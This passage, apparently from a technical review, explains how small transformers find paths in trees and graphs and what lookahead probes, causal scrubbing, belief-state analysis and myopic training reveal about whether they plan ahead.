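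In a binary tree, a node can have two children but only one parent. On the way down, the network may have to choose between two children, and neither child's own edge shows which one leads to the goal. The path up from the goal involves no such choice. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a theoretical study of the same task, therefore splits finding the downward path into two steps, finding the upward path and then reversing it. Brinkmann and colleagues' network can't write out the upward path first, because its first output must be the next node on the way down, so it has to find the upward path within a single pass through its layers.

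When a node has only one child, the network needs no lookahead because it can get the next step directly from the edge list. Long paths have few forks. A path of 13 edges uses 14 of the 16 nodes, so it has at most two. Accuracy averaged over all steps, for the network or for a probe, therefore includes many easy steps.

The network has six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as Leela. It trained on 150,000 trees with their edges in random order. On 15,000 new trees, it wrote the complete path correctly 99.7% of the time. It can't have memorised the answers, because the researchers' formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ possible trees.

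### Climbing from the goal

For each edge in the list, the attention head in the first layer copies the parent to the child's position, so that one position holds both ends of the edge. It also copies the goal to the current position, the last in the text so far, where the network produces its next output.

The researchers call the heads in the following layers deduction heads. A deduction head takes the node that the previous layer brought to the current position, finds the edge in which that node is the child, and copies in the parent. Each layer climbs one edge, so layers 2 to 6 can climb five. The researchers call the procedure backward chaining, an older AI term for reasoning from a goal back to a starting point.

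One of Brinkmann and colleagues' illustrations is small enough to work by hand. The edges are 2→1, 3→2, 0→4 and 0→3, the goal is 1 and the root is 0. The root's children are 3 and 4, and only 3 leads to the goal. The table shows which node each layer brings to the current position as the network writes the path:

| Layer | At node 0 | At node 3 | At node 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (the goal) | 1 (the goal) | 1 (the goal) |
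| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 (current node) |
| 3 | 3 | 3 (current node) | |
| 4 | 0 (current node) | | |
| Next node written | 3 | 2 | 1 |

At node 0, layer 1 brings in the goal. Layer 2 finds the edge 2→1 and brings in 2, layer 3 finds 3→2 and brings in 3, and layer 4 finds 0→3 and arrives at the current node. The climb reached 3 just before the current node, so 3 is the next step. After writing 3, the network repeats the whole climb with 3 as the current node.

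It is less clear how the network stops in the right place. The paper notes that the head in layer 6 no longer acts as a deduction head when the root is four edges from the goal, but doesn't identify what switches the head off. An earlier hackathon paper by two of the same researchers, *Interpreting Planning in Transformers* (Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues, 2023), offers a guess based on attention patterns that the feed-forward steps check whether the climb is complete, but does not test it.

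### Paths of more than five edges

*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes the number of layers as the main limit on reasoning that a model does without writing out its steps. Brinkmann and colleagues' network partly gets around this limit by climbing the tree from several places at once.

The transformer works out other stretches of path at positions in the edge list that it no longer needs for anything else, which the researchers call register tokens. Some of these are punctuation, and others are parents that the first layer has already copied to their children's positions. Each register token climbs the tree from some node, its subgoal, while the current position climbs from the goal. In the last two layers, the current position copies in the stored stretches that overlap with its own, which moves it up several edges at a time.

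One of the paper's trees has the ten-edge path 12→10→0→8→1→5→11→7→4→13→15. At node 12 the network must choose between 10 and 14. By the end of layer 4, the current position has climbed three edges from the goal, from 15 to 7, and is still six edges below 10. Suppose that one register token started at 7 and another at 1. They would by then hold the stretches from 7 up to 1 and from 1 up to 10, and joining both to the current position's own stretch would give the answer. (These two subgoals are only for illustration.)

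The network chooses its subgoals without information about the goal, because the goal comes after the edge list and information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Most register tokens usually have the same subgoal. For example, position 36 usually starts from node 6, unless node 6 is a leaf or has not yet appeared in the list. Because the nodes are numbered randomly, the stored stretch could be anywhere in the tree, including on a branch that the network won't take. Storing it is close to the pre-caching that Wu and colleagues describe, and becomes lookahead only when the network uses the stretch to choose its next node.

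A probe on the register tokens after layer 4 recovered the stored stretches with an F1 score of 0.93. The researchers derived the probe's labels from the heads' attention patterns, so the result confirms that the register tokens store what the heads attended to. To test whether the network uses this information, they replaced the register tokens' activations after layer 4 with those from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges, a minimal effect at five, and a large effect on longer paths. The lack of an effect on short paths shows that the replacement doesn't just damage the network in general.

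### Avoiding dead ends

Even on long paths, the predictions depended on more than the register tokens. The heads in the last two layers also apply a simple rule that favours the current node's non-leaf children. Brinkmann and colleagues call this one-step lookahead.

These heads attend to every edge except those leading out of the current node. Each edge they attend to raises the score of its parent and lowers the score of its child, and every node already on the path lowers its own score. At node 0 in the small tree, the heads skip 0→4 and 0→3, which leaves 2→1 and 3→2. If each effect is one point, node 3 gains a point, node 2 gains one and loses one, and node 1 loses one. Node 4 stays at zero because the heads skip its only edge. The rule therefore gives the correct next node, 3 rather than 4, without following either branch to the goal.

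The rule works particularly well on long paths, where few nodes are left over to form a misleading branch. A path of 14 edges leaves only one other node in the tree, which must be a leaf, so avoiding leaves gets every step right except possibly the last. The 99.7% accuracy is therefore not evidence that the network works out the whole route on every tree.

Probes could identify the current node's children, and whether they were leaves, only in the late layers. For the children, the F1 score was 0 after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6. A successful probe identifies the available next nodes, including any the network won't choose. If the current node has only one child, that child is also the correct next node, and the probe can't show whether the network chose it by climbing the tree from the goal.

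### Causal scrubbing

A probe at a child's position identified the full edge with an F1 score of 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. At the parent's position, the score rose only to 0.19, as expected, because the child comes later in the text. The score for identifying the goal at the current position rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

The researchers tested the climb itself with a method from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. An explanation of a network implies that some of its activations are interchangeable. If an activation records only a certain fact, replacing it with the same activation from any other input where that fact is the same should not change the network's behaviour.

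In this case the hypothesis is that the head in layer ℓ writes the node that is ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. In the small tree, the head in layer 3 should write node 3. Its output should therefore be interchangeable with that of the same head on any tree in which node 3 is two edges above the goal, however different the trees are otherwise. The researchers measured how much of the network's performance survived such replacements:

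share recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

L is the loss, a measure of prediction error. Its three values are for the network with replaced activations, uniform guessing and the intact network. A share of 1 means the replacement left the loss unchanged, 0 means the network did no better than guessing, and a negative share means it did worse.

For paths of up to five edges, the share was close to 1. On longer paths, the first four layers still fitted the hypothesis, but replacements in the last two made the network assign high probability to wrong nodes. The heads in those two layers therefore can't be only deduction heads, which led the researchers to look for the other mechanisms.

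The high shares are less informative for the shortest paths. If the goal is two edges away, the network hardly needs the heads in layers 5 and 6, so their outputs might be replaceable under almost any hypothesis. The results for paths of four and five edges are better evidence because the climb needs more of the layers.

In a second version of the test, the researchers did not replace the activations that the last two heads read from the register tokens and from the children's positions in the edge list. The network then kept most of its performance at every path length. This fits their account of long paths, but the test is weaker because replacing fewer activations makes it easier to pass. The result shows where the last two heads get their information, but much less about what they do with it.

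The explanation has other gaps. The researchers checked the weights directly for only the first two layers, because the feed-forward steps make the same analysis intractable in later layers. They also did their detailed analysis on edge lists sorted from the leaves up to the root, although the network was trained on shuffled lists. In the earlier hackathon work, Sheshadri and colleagues saw that with shuffled lists the network also did some climbing at the children's positions, which is possible only if the edge above comes earlier in the list. Sorting from the leaves up rules this out. On an ordinary shuffled prompt, the network may therefore keep parts of the path in other places.

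### What a lookahead probe should find

Brinkmann and colleagues did not train a separate probe for each later node on the path, so the predictions here are inferences from the mechanism. Suppose the goal is d edges from the current node, with d no more than 5. The node k steps ahead should first become readable at the current position after layer

ℓ = d − k + 1

On a five-edge path, the nodes should become readable in reverse order, starting with the goal after layer 1. The nodes four, three and two steps ahead should follow after layers 2, 3 and 4, and the next node only after layer 5.

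The paper comes closest to testing this by replacing the network's later layers with a linear map trained to predict the next node from the activations at that point. For four example trees, the researchers plotted the map's top prediction after each layer and presented the plots as further evidence of the climb. But because the map was trained only to predict the next node, the experiment doesn't measure when each of the other nodes becomes readable.

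*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) independently supports this backward order. It studies an eight-layer transformer trained on graphs with several equal branches leading out from a centre. On the harder graphs it solved, the transformer's attention went to the target in the shallow layers and then back along the path towards the centre in deeper ones. However, some of the models in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) search partly forwards, and *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) found that nodes became readable in forward order in transformers that reuse the same layers.

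The tree network works backwards from the goal, so a researcher who assumed that plans extend outwards from the present would probably misjudge it. After layer 2 on a five-edge path, probes should find the last two nodes and none of the nearer ones. At that layer the network represents its goal but has no plan for reaching it, whereas by layer 5 it has one. The goal is the most distant target but also the least informative, because the network copies it from the prompt and a probe can read it perfectly after one layer.

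Lookahead probes usually predict the token k steps ahead, which is a poor target for this network. The layer at which that token appears depends on the length of the path, so averaging over many trees would obscure the pattern. A linear probe would also have to identify which of several stored nodes is k steps ahead. A better target would be the node j edges above the goal, which should become readable after layer j + 1 regardless of path length, as long as j is no more than 5 and the node lies on the path. Probes for a fixed number of steps ahead also worked badly on the Sokoban agent.

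On long paths, a probe's results also depend on which token position it reads. In the ten-edge example, after layer 4, the current position should hold only the goal and the three nodes above it. A probe there would miss the other six nodes between the current node and the goal, some of which may be stored at register tokens. Probing the register tokens would recover more of the path, but it would also pick up parts of branches the network never takes.

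Interventions, including the causality test for a causally represented plan, could also mislead. If a researcher edited the activations at the root so that a probe decoded a different route, the next node might change. But at the position after that, the network would climb again from the goal in the prompt, and the rest of the edited route would probably have no effect. The researcher would have to repeat the edit at every position or change the goal early in the network. When Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the activations at the goal's position before the first layer, the network's choice changed greatly, but the same replacement after that layer had little effect.

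## Graph path-finders that use other algorithms

The tree transformer works back from the goal one edge at a time. Other small transformers find paths about as accurately using different computations, so a lookahead probe should not give the same result on all of them. A useful way to compare them is to probe for the node two steps ahead on the route. If a probe finds this node in the tree transformer before the network outputs the next one, it has usually found part of a plan. In other path-finders, it may have found a stored distance, something memorized in training, or information the network never uses.

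### Merging sets of reachable nodes

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* uses directed acyclic graphs. A node in these graphs can have several parents, so even a backward search from the goal can run into dead ends. The prompt lists the edges, the start and the goal, and the network outputs only the next node. The network has six layers with one attention head each, and every position can attend to every other.

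The network's performance depended heavily on its training graphs. In randomly generated graphs, the right choice rarely depends on anything more than a step or two away, and a network trained on them did badly when it had to look further. The researchers therefore generated graphs that required each search distance equally often and on which simple rules of thumb were little help. After training on 883 million of these, the network was almost perfect on graphs of up to 41 nodes.

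According to the researchers, each node's position stores a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. Suppose the graph has two branches, 1→2→3→4→5→6 and 1→7→8→9→10→11, and the network has to get from 1 to 6. Node 2's position first stores {2, 3}. The next layer merges this with the set stored at 3, giving {2, 3, 4}. The layer after that merges the result with the set at 4, which by now is {4, 5, 6}, giving {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. The set therefore reaches one step ahead, then two, then four. Node 7's set has grown equally fast but doesn't contain 6, so the network should move to 2.

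To test this, the researchers reconstructed the computation separately for each input:

1. They ran the network and recorded its activations, attention weights and output.
2. In the last layer, they changed each attention weight that feeds the answer, first to zero and then to a large value. A weight counted as important if either change clearly lowered the score of the network's original answer.
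3. They did the same in earlier layers, and also counted weights that altered the important attention in the last layer.
4. For each important weight, they replaced node numbers and erased positions in the input to find out which of them the weight depended on.
5. Working up from the first layer, they kept an attention step only if the two positions it connects already held the information it depends on, and only if a chain of such steps led to the answer.

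The researchers applied this method to 2,000 inputs, 100 for each search distance. They counted an input as explained if an unbroken chain of merges carried all the route's nodes to the position where the network gives its answer. Almost all inputs passed, and the method did not find the algorithm in a network with random weights. This is good evidence that the merging happens, but weaker evidence that the network does nothing else, because the researchers discarded attention steps that did not fit their categories and accept that other heuristics may contribute on some inputs.

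In this network, the result of a probe for node 3 depends on which position the probe reads. At node 2's position it would succeed early, but only because the prompt contains the edge 2→3. At node 1's position it might find both 3 and 8, since both are two steps away. The best place to probe is the answer's position in the last layer. The chain of merges brings 3 there because node 3 links 2 to the goal, so a probe that found 3 and rejected 8 would probably be detecting lookahead. The layer at which 3 first appears should vary, because the network often merges smaller sets than it could.

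The algorithm describes only the networks that learned the task, and fewer networks learned it as the graphs grew. For eight-layer networks, with 14 training runs at each graph size, the share of successful runs fell almost to zero on the largest graphs. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, bigger networks did not reliably need less training. Letting the network write out its search made the task easier, but it still had trouble learning the task as the graphs grew.

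### What depth allows in theory

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs about how many layers a transformer needs for depth-first search. The search moves to an unvisited child if there is one and otherwise returns to the parent. The network outputs every move, including the steps back to a parent.

A layer's size here is its number of heads times its width times its numerical precision. For a graph with N nodes, a single layer needs a size of at least order N² on dense graphs. With two layers, order N log N is enough. The first layer copies information from each token to the next, so one position holds both ends of an edge. In the second layer, one head favours unvisited children and a weaker one favours the parent.

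Extra layers can add lookahead. For k layers, with k at least 3, Ma and Sojoudi construct a network that checks whether any unvisited child leads to the goal within

L = 1 + 2^(k−3)

steps of the current node. L is 2, 3, 5 and 9 for three, four, five and six layers. The distance searched beyond each child, L − 1, doubles with every layer after the third. By comparison, the six-layer tree transformer climbs only five edges from the goal at its current position.

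Ma and Sojoudi chose the weights of these networks by hand, so the constructions show what a transformer of a given depth can compute, but training may never produce them. Their proof about training covers only the two-layer network, with its first layer fixed in advance and a highly symmetrical set of examples. The trained network's behaviour matched the proof's predictions in an experiment on random 16-node graphs. The proof does not cover the deeper construction, although the paper says at one point that training can reach it. The merging networks are better evidence that training can produce something similar, though their sets often grow more slowly than the theory allows.

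The two-layer network explores by writing down its moves, so it searches without looking ahead. Suppose it is at node 0, whose children 1 and 2 are both dead ends. It will visit one child and come back, so it will be at node 0 again two moves later, whichever child it picks. A probe could predict this from the current node alone.

### Comparing distances between edges

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write the shortest path between two nodes in undirected graphs of up to ten nodes. Accuracy on new graphs was 99.42%. Two layers are too few to follow a long path one edge per layer. During training, the network learned single-edge paths first and then improved on all longer paths together, which also suggests that it does not build long routes out of short ones.

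The transformer's first layer gives each edge a vector, and edges that are close in the graph get similar vectors. The distances between these vectors closely match those from a standard method that takes each edge's coordinates from the eigenvectors of a matrix describing the line graph. In the line graph, each edge of the original graph becomes a point, and two points are linked if their edges share a node. In the transformer's second layer, some heads attend to the edges at the current node and others to the edges at the target.

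Cohen and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, Spectral Line Navigation, which chooses the edge

e* = argmin over e of min over f of ‖xₑ − x_f‖

where e is any edge at the current node, f is any edge at the target, and x is an edge's coordinates. Take a graph that is just a line, E–A–B–C–D, with the network at A and the target at D. One coordinate per edge is enough:

| Edge | Coordinate | Distance from target edge CD |
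|---|---|---|
| EA | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| AB | 0.71 | 1.71 |
| BC | −0.71 | 0.29 |
| CD | −1.00 | 0 |

At A, the choice is between EA and AB. AB is closer to CD, so the next node is B. At B, BC is closer than AB, so the next node is C. The algorithm reaches D without working out the whole route.

Spectral Line Navigation found the shortest path in 99.32% of tests, nearly the same rate as the transformer. This is weak evidence that the two work in the same way, because any good path-finding method would score close to 100%. Failures on the same graphs would be stronger evidence. The algorithm also needed more coordinates on some graphs than on others, and the researchers seem to have used whatever number worked for each graph, which would inflate its score.

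The match between distances is stronger evidence, with a correlation of 0.92 in one network, though other measures of closeness in a graph might match about as well. The researchers also predicted that a network would need more activations per position than the number of edges in the largest graph, which is 45 for ten nodes. Networks with 64 activations per position learned the task, and one with 32 failed. The smaller network learned when the graphs had at most 25 edges, but not when they had up to 35. The researchers report no experiment that edited the edge vectors to see whether the route changed.

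On the five-node line, a probe at A would probably find C, but only because C belongs to the target's edge, which the second layer attends to. If there were several more nodes between C and D, the probe should fail, since the algorithm doesn't need to identify C until the network reaches B. A more powerful probe that read all the edge vectors at once might still recover C, but the probe itself would be working out the route from the distances between nodes. The network computes those distances before the start and target appear in the prompt.

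### Recalling a graph from training

The networks described so far can't memorise routes, because the nodes are numbered differently in each example. In *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025) instead drew all their training examples from one larger graph with fixed node numbers. Each prompt listed a small part of that graph and asked for a path within it.

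The network learned the larger graph and could output a node's neighbours given only that node's number. When the larger graph had ten nodes, the network learned to produce valid routes from prompts that gave a start and an end node but no edges before it learned to use only the edges listed in a prompt. With 50 nodes, some of its paths used edges from the larger graph that were not in the prompt.

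For example, suppose the larger graph contains two routes from 4 to 7, one through 5 and one through 6, and the prompt lists only the edges 4–6 and 6–7. A network relying on memory may answer 4, 5, 7, although the only correct answer is 4, 6, 7.

Memory was only part of the explanation, since the network eventually reached 99% accuracy on prompts from the 50-node graph. Dai and colleagues traced which tokens contributed to an answer, using a method similar to the one Lin and colleagues used on the chess network BT4. In one example where the answer was the path 4, 5, 7, the network combined the edges 4–5 and 5–7 to predict 5. The study shows that the network both uses memory and combines edges, but not how much each contributes to a typical answer.

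In that example, a probe for the node two steps ahead would trivially find 7, because the prompt gives 7 as the goal. On a longer path, the probe could also succeed by reading connections the network had memorised, since each node always has the same neighbours in the larger graph. A researcher could check for this by removing an edge from the prompt so that the correct route changes. If the probe still predicted the old route, it would be reading those memorised connections.

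### A star graph that teaches a shortcut

A network can also learn to follow paths without learning to choose between them. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) used star-shaped graphs, in which several arms of equal length lead out from a central node. The goal is at the end of one arm, and the network has to write the path to it from the centre. If the arms are 0→1→2→3 and 0→4→5→6 and the goal is 3, only the first step requires a choice, between 1 and 4. A network could make that choice by working backwards from 3, as the tree transformer would.

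Ordinary next-token training makes this hard to learn. When the network learns to predict each node of the answer, it receives the correct earlier nodes as input, so to predict 2 it only has to look up the edge that starts at 1. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. Once the network has learned the lookup, predicting the later nodes no longer trains it to plan. Predicting the first node still requires planning, but the network gets it right only if it performs every backward step correctly, so training barely rewards partial progress.

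Networks trained this way chose the right arm no more often than chance (50% with two arms). This was true of small transformers, the pretrained language model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. When the researchers forced a network to start down a random arm, it nearly always followed that arm to the end, whether or not the goal was there.

This network is a useful test for probes. At node 0 it has not computed which arm to take, so a probe for the node two steps ahead should do no better than guessing between 2 and 5. But a probe for the node three steps ahead should be right every time, because that node is always the goal. The goal is also easy for the network to learn. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) tracked the order in which a network learned the parts of the answer and found that it learned the goal second, after the start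 node. A researcher who probed only three steps ahead might conclude that the network plans, even though it picks its first step at random.

### What later work changed

Bachmann and Nagarajan had already shown that small networks could solve the task when they wrote the path backwards, from the goal to the centre, so the architecture did not cause the failure. They also tried hiding the correct earlier nodes during training, which removes the shortcut. This worked on some of the easier graphs, and in one case the network learned the later nodes first, as it would if working backwards. On most graphs, the network could not even fit the training data.

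Xu and colleagues found that next-token training doesn't always fail. Their small transformer, which had to predict only the first step, solved most graphs with three nodes on each arm beyond the centre, but did no better than chance with four. This is consistent with Bachmann and Nagarajan's earlier result, because their "length 5" paths count the centre and so also have four nodes beyond it. Among larger models, GPT-4o reached five nodes after additional training, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with only a few worked examples in its prompt. These figures are generous, because a model counted as reaching a length if it beat chance with at least one number of arms.

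Xu and colleagues also explain that the merging networks could search much further because they trained on short and long searches together, which let them learn a single step on easy examples and then repeat it. Xu and colleagues trained each of their own networks on only one length, so it had to discover the whole procedure at once. Language models that had learned five steps could often solve graphs that needed up to eight, so discovering the procedure seems to be harder than extending it.

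Changing what the network has to predict can also help. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained networks on stars with two arms and five-node paths. Accuracy stayed at 50% with next-token training but reached 100% when the network was trained to predict one extra token at each step. They prove that, in a simplified two-layer network, the extra prediction teaches the first layer to find the goal, and the second layer then learns to follow an edge back from it. Ordinary next-token training also began to work on binary trees, which have a choice at every step and so remove the shortcut. However, *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that predicting extra tokens failed on a larger star with five arms.

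### The same star stored in the weights

The most surprising exception leaves the training objective unchanged. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on one enormous star instead of giving them a new star in each prompt. The networks memorised its edges and learned the full paths to some of the goals. The researchers then gave the networks goals on other arms, whose full paths were not in the training data.

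Next-token training now succeeded on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes and paths of six to ten steps. It worked even when the researchers trained the networks only on single edges and on the first step of each path, which had been impossible to learn in the original task. In the best cases, the networks chose the right arm for every new goal.

They could do this because the vectors representing the nodes reflected the structure of the graph. The goal at the end of an arm had a vector close to that of the first node on the same arm. In the small star above, 3 would lie closer to 1 than to 4, so the network could choose 1 by comparing distances, without following the path through 2. The vectors formed these clusters even when the network had trained only on edges, with no path-finding. The researchers trace the effect to a general tendency of gradient-based training, but they can't yet fully explain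 why it occurs in transformers.

A probe for the next-but-one node, 2, might well succeed here, since 2 probably lies in the same cluster as 1 and 3. But the probe would be reading a stored distance, and it could easily confuse 2 with other nodes on a longer arm. An intervention should distinguish this network from the tree transformer. Changing the vector for 2 should not affect the first step here, because the network compares 3 with 1 directly. In the tree transformer, 2 is a link in the chain from the goal back to the start, so removing it should break the chain.

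## Networks whose future is decodable without a plan

All the path-finding networks had a goal, even those that reached it without a plan. Researchers can get a competent network with no goal by training a transformer on the output of a simple random process whose later tokens are partly predictable.

### A three-state example

A hidden Markov model is a process that moves between states an observer can't see and emits a token with each move. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate the idea with a process that endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a random digit. It has three states:

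- In state A, it emits 0 and moves to B.
- In state B, it emits 1 and moves to C.
- In state C, it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to A.

The belief state is the probability that an ideal observer would give to each hidden state after seeing the tokens so far. If η is the belief as a row of probabilities, then seeing token x changes it to

η′ = η T_x / sum(η T_x)

The matrix T_x holds the probability, for every pair of states, of emitting x while moving from the first state to the second. Dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to one. The table works this out for an observer who starts with no information:

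| Digits seen | Belief in A, B, C | Next digit is 0 | Second digit is 0 | Third digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% |

All three beliefs give the same forecast for the next digit but different forecasts for the two after it. Once the observer is certain of the state, as in the last row, it stays certain. It can then predict two digits in every three perfectly and has to guess the third, for an average accuracy of 83%. This average is the same whether the digit is two steps ahead or two hundred.

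A linear probe could do equally well. The forecast for any later token is

P(token k steps ahead is x) = sum(η Tᵏ⁻¹ T_x)

where T is the sum of the matrices for all the tokens. For a given k and x, this is just a weighted sum of the probabilities in η. If a linear probe can read the belief state from a network's activations, other linear probes can read the forecast for every later token.

A network that tracks this process carries information about the process's whole future, but it has nothing to plan. It assigns each option for the random digit a 50% probability, and the digits that follow are the same whichever option comes up.

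### Belief states in trained networks

Shai and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on two other processes and used linear regression to look for the belief states. One process had three states and three tokens, and its belief states formed a fractal. The regression recovered that shape from the last layer.

The other process emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same forecast for the next digit, but the network still represented those states differently. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, whereas distances between next-digit forecasts explained only 31%. No single layer held the full pattern, so probing one layer at a time would have missed it.

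Shai and colleagues explain why training on the next token would preserve distinctions that don't affect the next token. Two histories with the same forecast now may need different forecasts later, so a network that discarded the difference would eventually make worse predictions. For recurrent networks this follows from a theorem. The argument is weaker for transformers because they can look back at earlier tokens through attention, and the researchers offer it there as a hypothesis that their results support. They did not test how the network updates its beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes the linear pattern as universal in recurrent networks and transformers, although someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the two-random-digits process without it.

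In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) found belief states for hidden Markov processes in six open language models that had never trained on those processes. Each model read 20,000 letters from each of 40 processes. At the best layer, linear probes explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in the belief state. The models can't have planned these letters, because a random process had already produced them.

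The researchers also edited the activations at the last ten positions to match the belief states of a different sequence. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the models' next-letter forecasts moved to match the new belief. Inserting random beliefs did not have this effect. A representation that forecasts many later tokens can therefore influence the output without being a plan. The experiments do not meet the full causality test for a plan, which requires later actions to change too, because they measured only the next forecast. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the edits affect later forecasts.

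### Training without gradients from later tokens

Probes can't easily distinguish pre-caching, in which a network prepares features for later tokens, from breadcrumbs, which are features that help with the current token and happen to help with later ones. Wu and colleagues changed the training instead.

In ordinary training, the error at one position adjusts the computation at that position and also, through attention, the computation at earlier positions whose results it used. The second adjustment trains the network to prepare for later positions. In "myopic" training, later positions can still read earlier activations, but their errors no longer adjust the computation that produced those activations. The difference in loss between a myopic network and an ordinary one, called the myopia gap, measures how much preparation helps.

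Wu and colleagues first built a task that requires preparation. At each position n, the network receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The correct output is

yₙ = zₙ · [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) · xₙ

The network only has to repeat the current number when the switch is off, but it has to add up ten sines from earlier positions when the switch is on. A two-layer network can compute sin(10xₙ) at every position in its first layer, although the value is of no immediate use there, and add up the stored values in its second layer. Without stored values, the second layer would have to compute all ten sines at once.

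The ordinary networks stored the sines. A linear probe recovered the current sine after the first layer, and the probe could not have computed it from xₙ, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no linear relationship. When p was 1%, each stored value had a 90% chance of never being used, but the network still learned to store it. Ordinary networks had losses between 0.003 and 0.096, and myopic ones between 0.97 and 1.26, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. These results are clear evidence of pre-caching, but not of lookahead.

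Language gave a different result. The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch in several ways:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |
| Myopic, but reading earlier activations from the ordinary network | 3.26 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the loss by 2.05, and the myopic network kept about 94% of that benefit even though its training did not reward preparing for later tokens. When a second network handled the preparation, so that the first could compute only what it needed for the present token, the first network's loss improved by only 0.02 (last row). Both results support the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

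Preparation mattered more in larger models. In the Pythia language models, the myopia gap grew with size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. However, the researchers started from normally trained models and retrained them on short passages of 64 tokens. Part of the gap may therefore come from disrupting models that already relied on prepared features.

Wu and colleagues trained networks to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a length of five or ten. With the longer padding, the ordinary network's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers rose to 99%, while the myopic network's fell from 39% to 5%. The ordinary network had apparently learned to use the extra positions for computation.

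### Later tests of pre-caching

The 2024 experiments used models that are very small by current standards, and they left out a third possibility. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, point out that a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature is useful at one position, the network may also compute it at others where it serves no purpose. They call this circuit sharing, and they developed a way to estimate how much it contributes to a feature during training, compared with pre-caching and the direct benefit for the next token.

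They applied the method to a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. It was trained on random games, so there was no strategy to learn. Probes could still decode the contents of squares that didn't affect which moves were legal next, though less accurately than for squares that did. For the squares that didn't matter, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero. Pre-caching contributed a little, and circuit sharing probably contributed more. Legal moves several turns later can be partly predicted from the current board, so this network also contains information about the future even though it learned no strategy.

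On simple children's stories, the loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without it, a much larger gap than Wu's team found for GPT-2. The two gaps may not be comparable. Wu's method still lets later errors train the weights that attention uses to read earlier activations, but the method Rofin and colleagues describe seems to block most of that training too. If so, part of their gap comes from weaker attention. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles did about equally well on networks trained with and without myopia, so the network doesn't need pre-caching to learn simple syntax.

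Their experiment on the language model Gemma 2 is the most directly relevant to lookahead probes. They removed many features, one at a time, and measured how much each removal changed the predictions for later tokens relative to the prediction for the next token. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions beyond the next one. The features that mainly affected later tokens contributed less to these maps than those that mainly affected the next token. Future-token probes on Gemma 2 therefore seem to read mostly breadcrumbs. However, the result is an average over ordinary text, so a plan that appeared only occasionally would hardly affect it.

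Changing the training objective can also make the future easier to decode. In *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 1.5 billion parameters to predict both the next token and their own activations several tokens ahead. They define anticipation cost as the loss in next-token performance divided by the gain in a future-token probe's accuracy. This was close to zero for their best variants and about a hundred times higher for two rival methods. So a model can carry more information about the future without losing much next-token performance, and a low anticipation cost doesn't rule out preparation. Variants of their method also solved up to ten percentage points more problems in an arithmetic planning game, but the probe scores alone can't show that better planning was the reason.

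### Shared information in grammar and path-finding

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues avoided probes and measured how much information a network's early computation shares with its later decisions. They took all the activations from the prompt, except those in the last layer, and compressed them into one of 256 codes. They compressed the last-layer activations behind each output token into one of 64 codes. Counting how often the codes occur together gives their mutual information:

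I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes. It is zero if the two codes are independent and grows as one predicts the other better. The researchers then divided each value by the largest in the same experiment, so the results show how the information changes with distance, but not its absolute amount.

In a network trained to produce sentences from a formal grammar, the information that the prompt's activations shared with the output fell to about a fifth of its starting value by the tenth output token. A network more than twice the size showed the same decline. In other networks, trained to find paths between a fixed start and goal, the shared information persisted. When a path had two nodes between start and goal, the prompt's activations shared more information with the second node than with the first, which the researchers compare to working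 backwards from the goal.

One would also expect persistence from dependence without planning. In the three-state process, a digit carries one bit of information when the state is unknown, and knowing the current state leaves an average of a third of a bit unknown about any later digit. The current state therefore gives two thirds of a bit about each later digit, whether it is the next or the hundredth. A network that tracked this process without planning would give a perfectly flat curve, flatter than any path-finder's.

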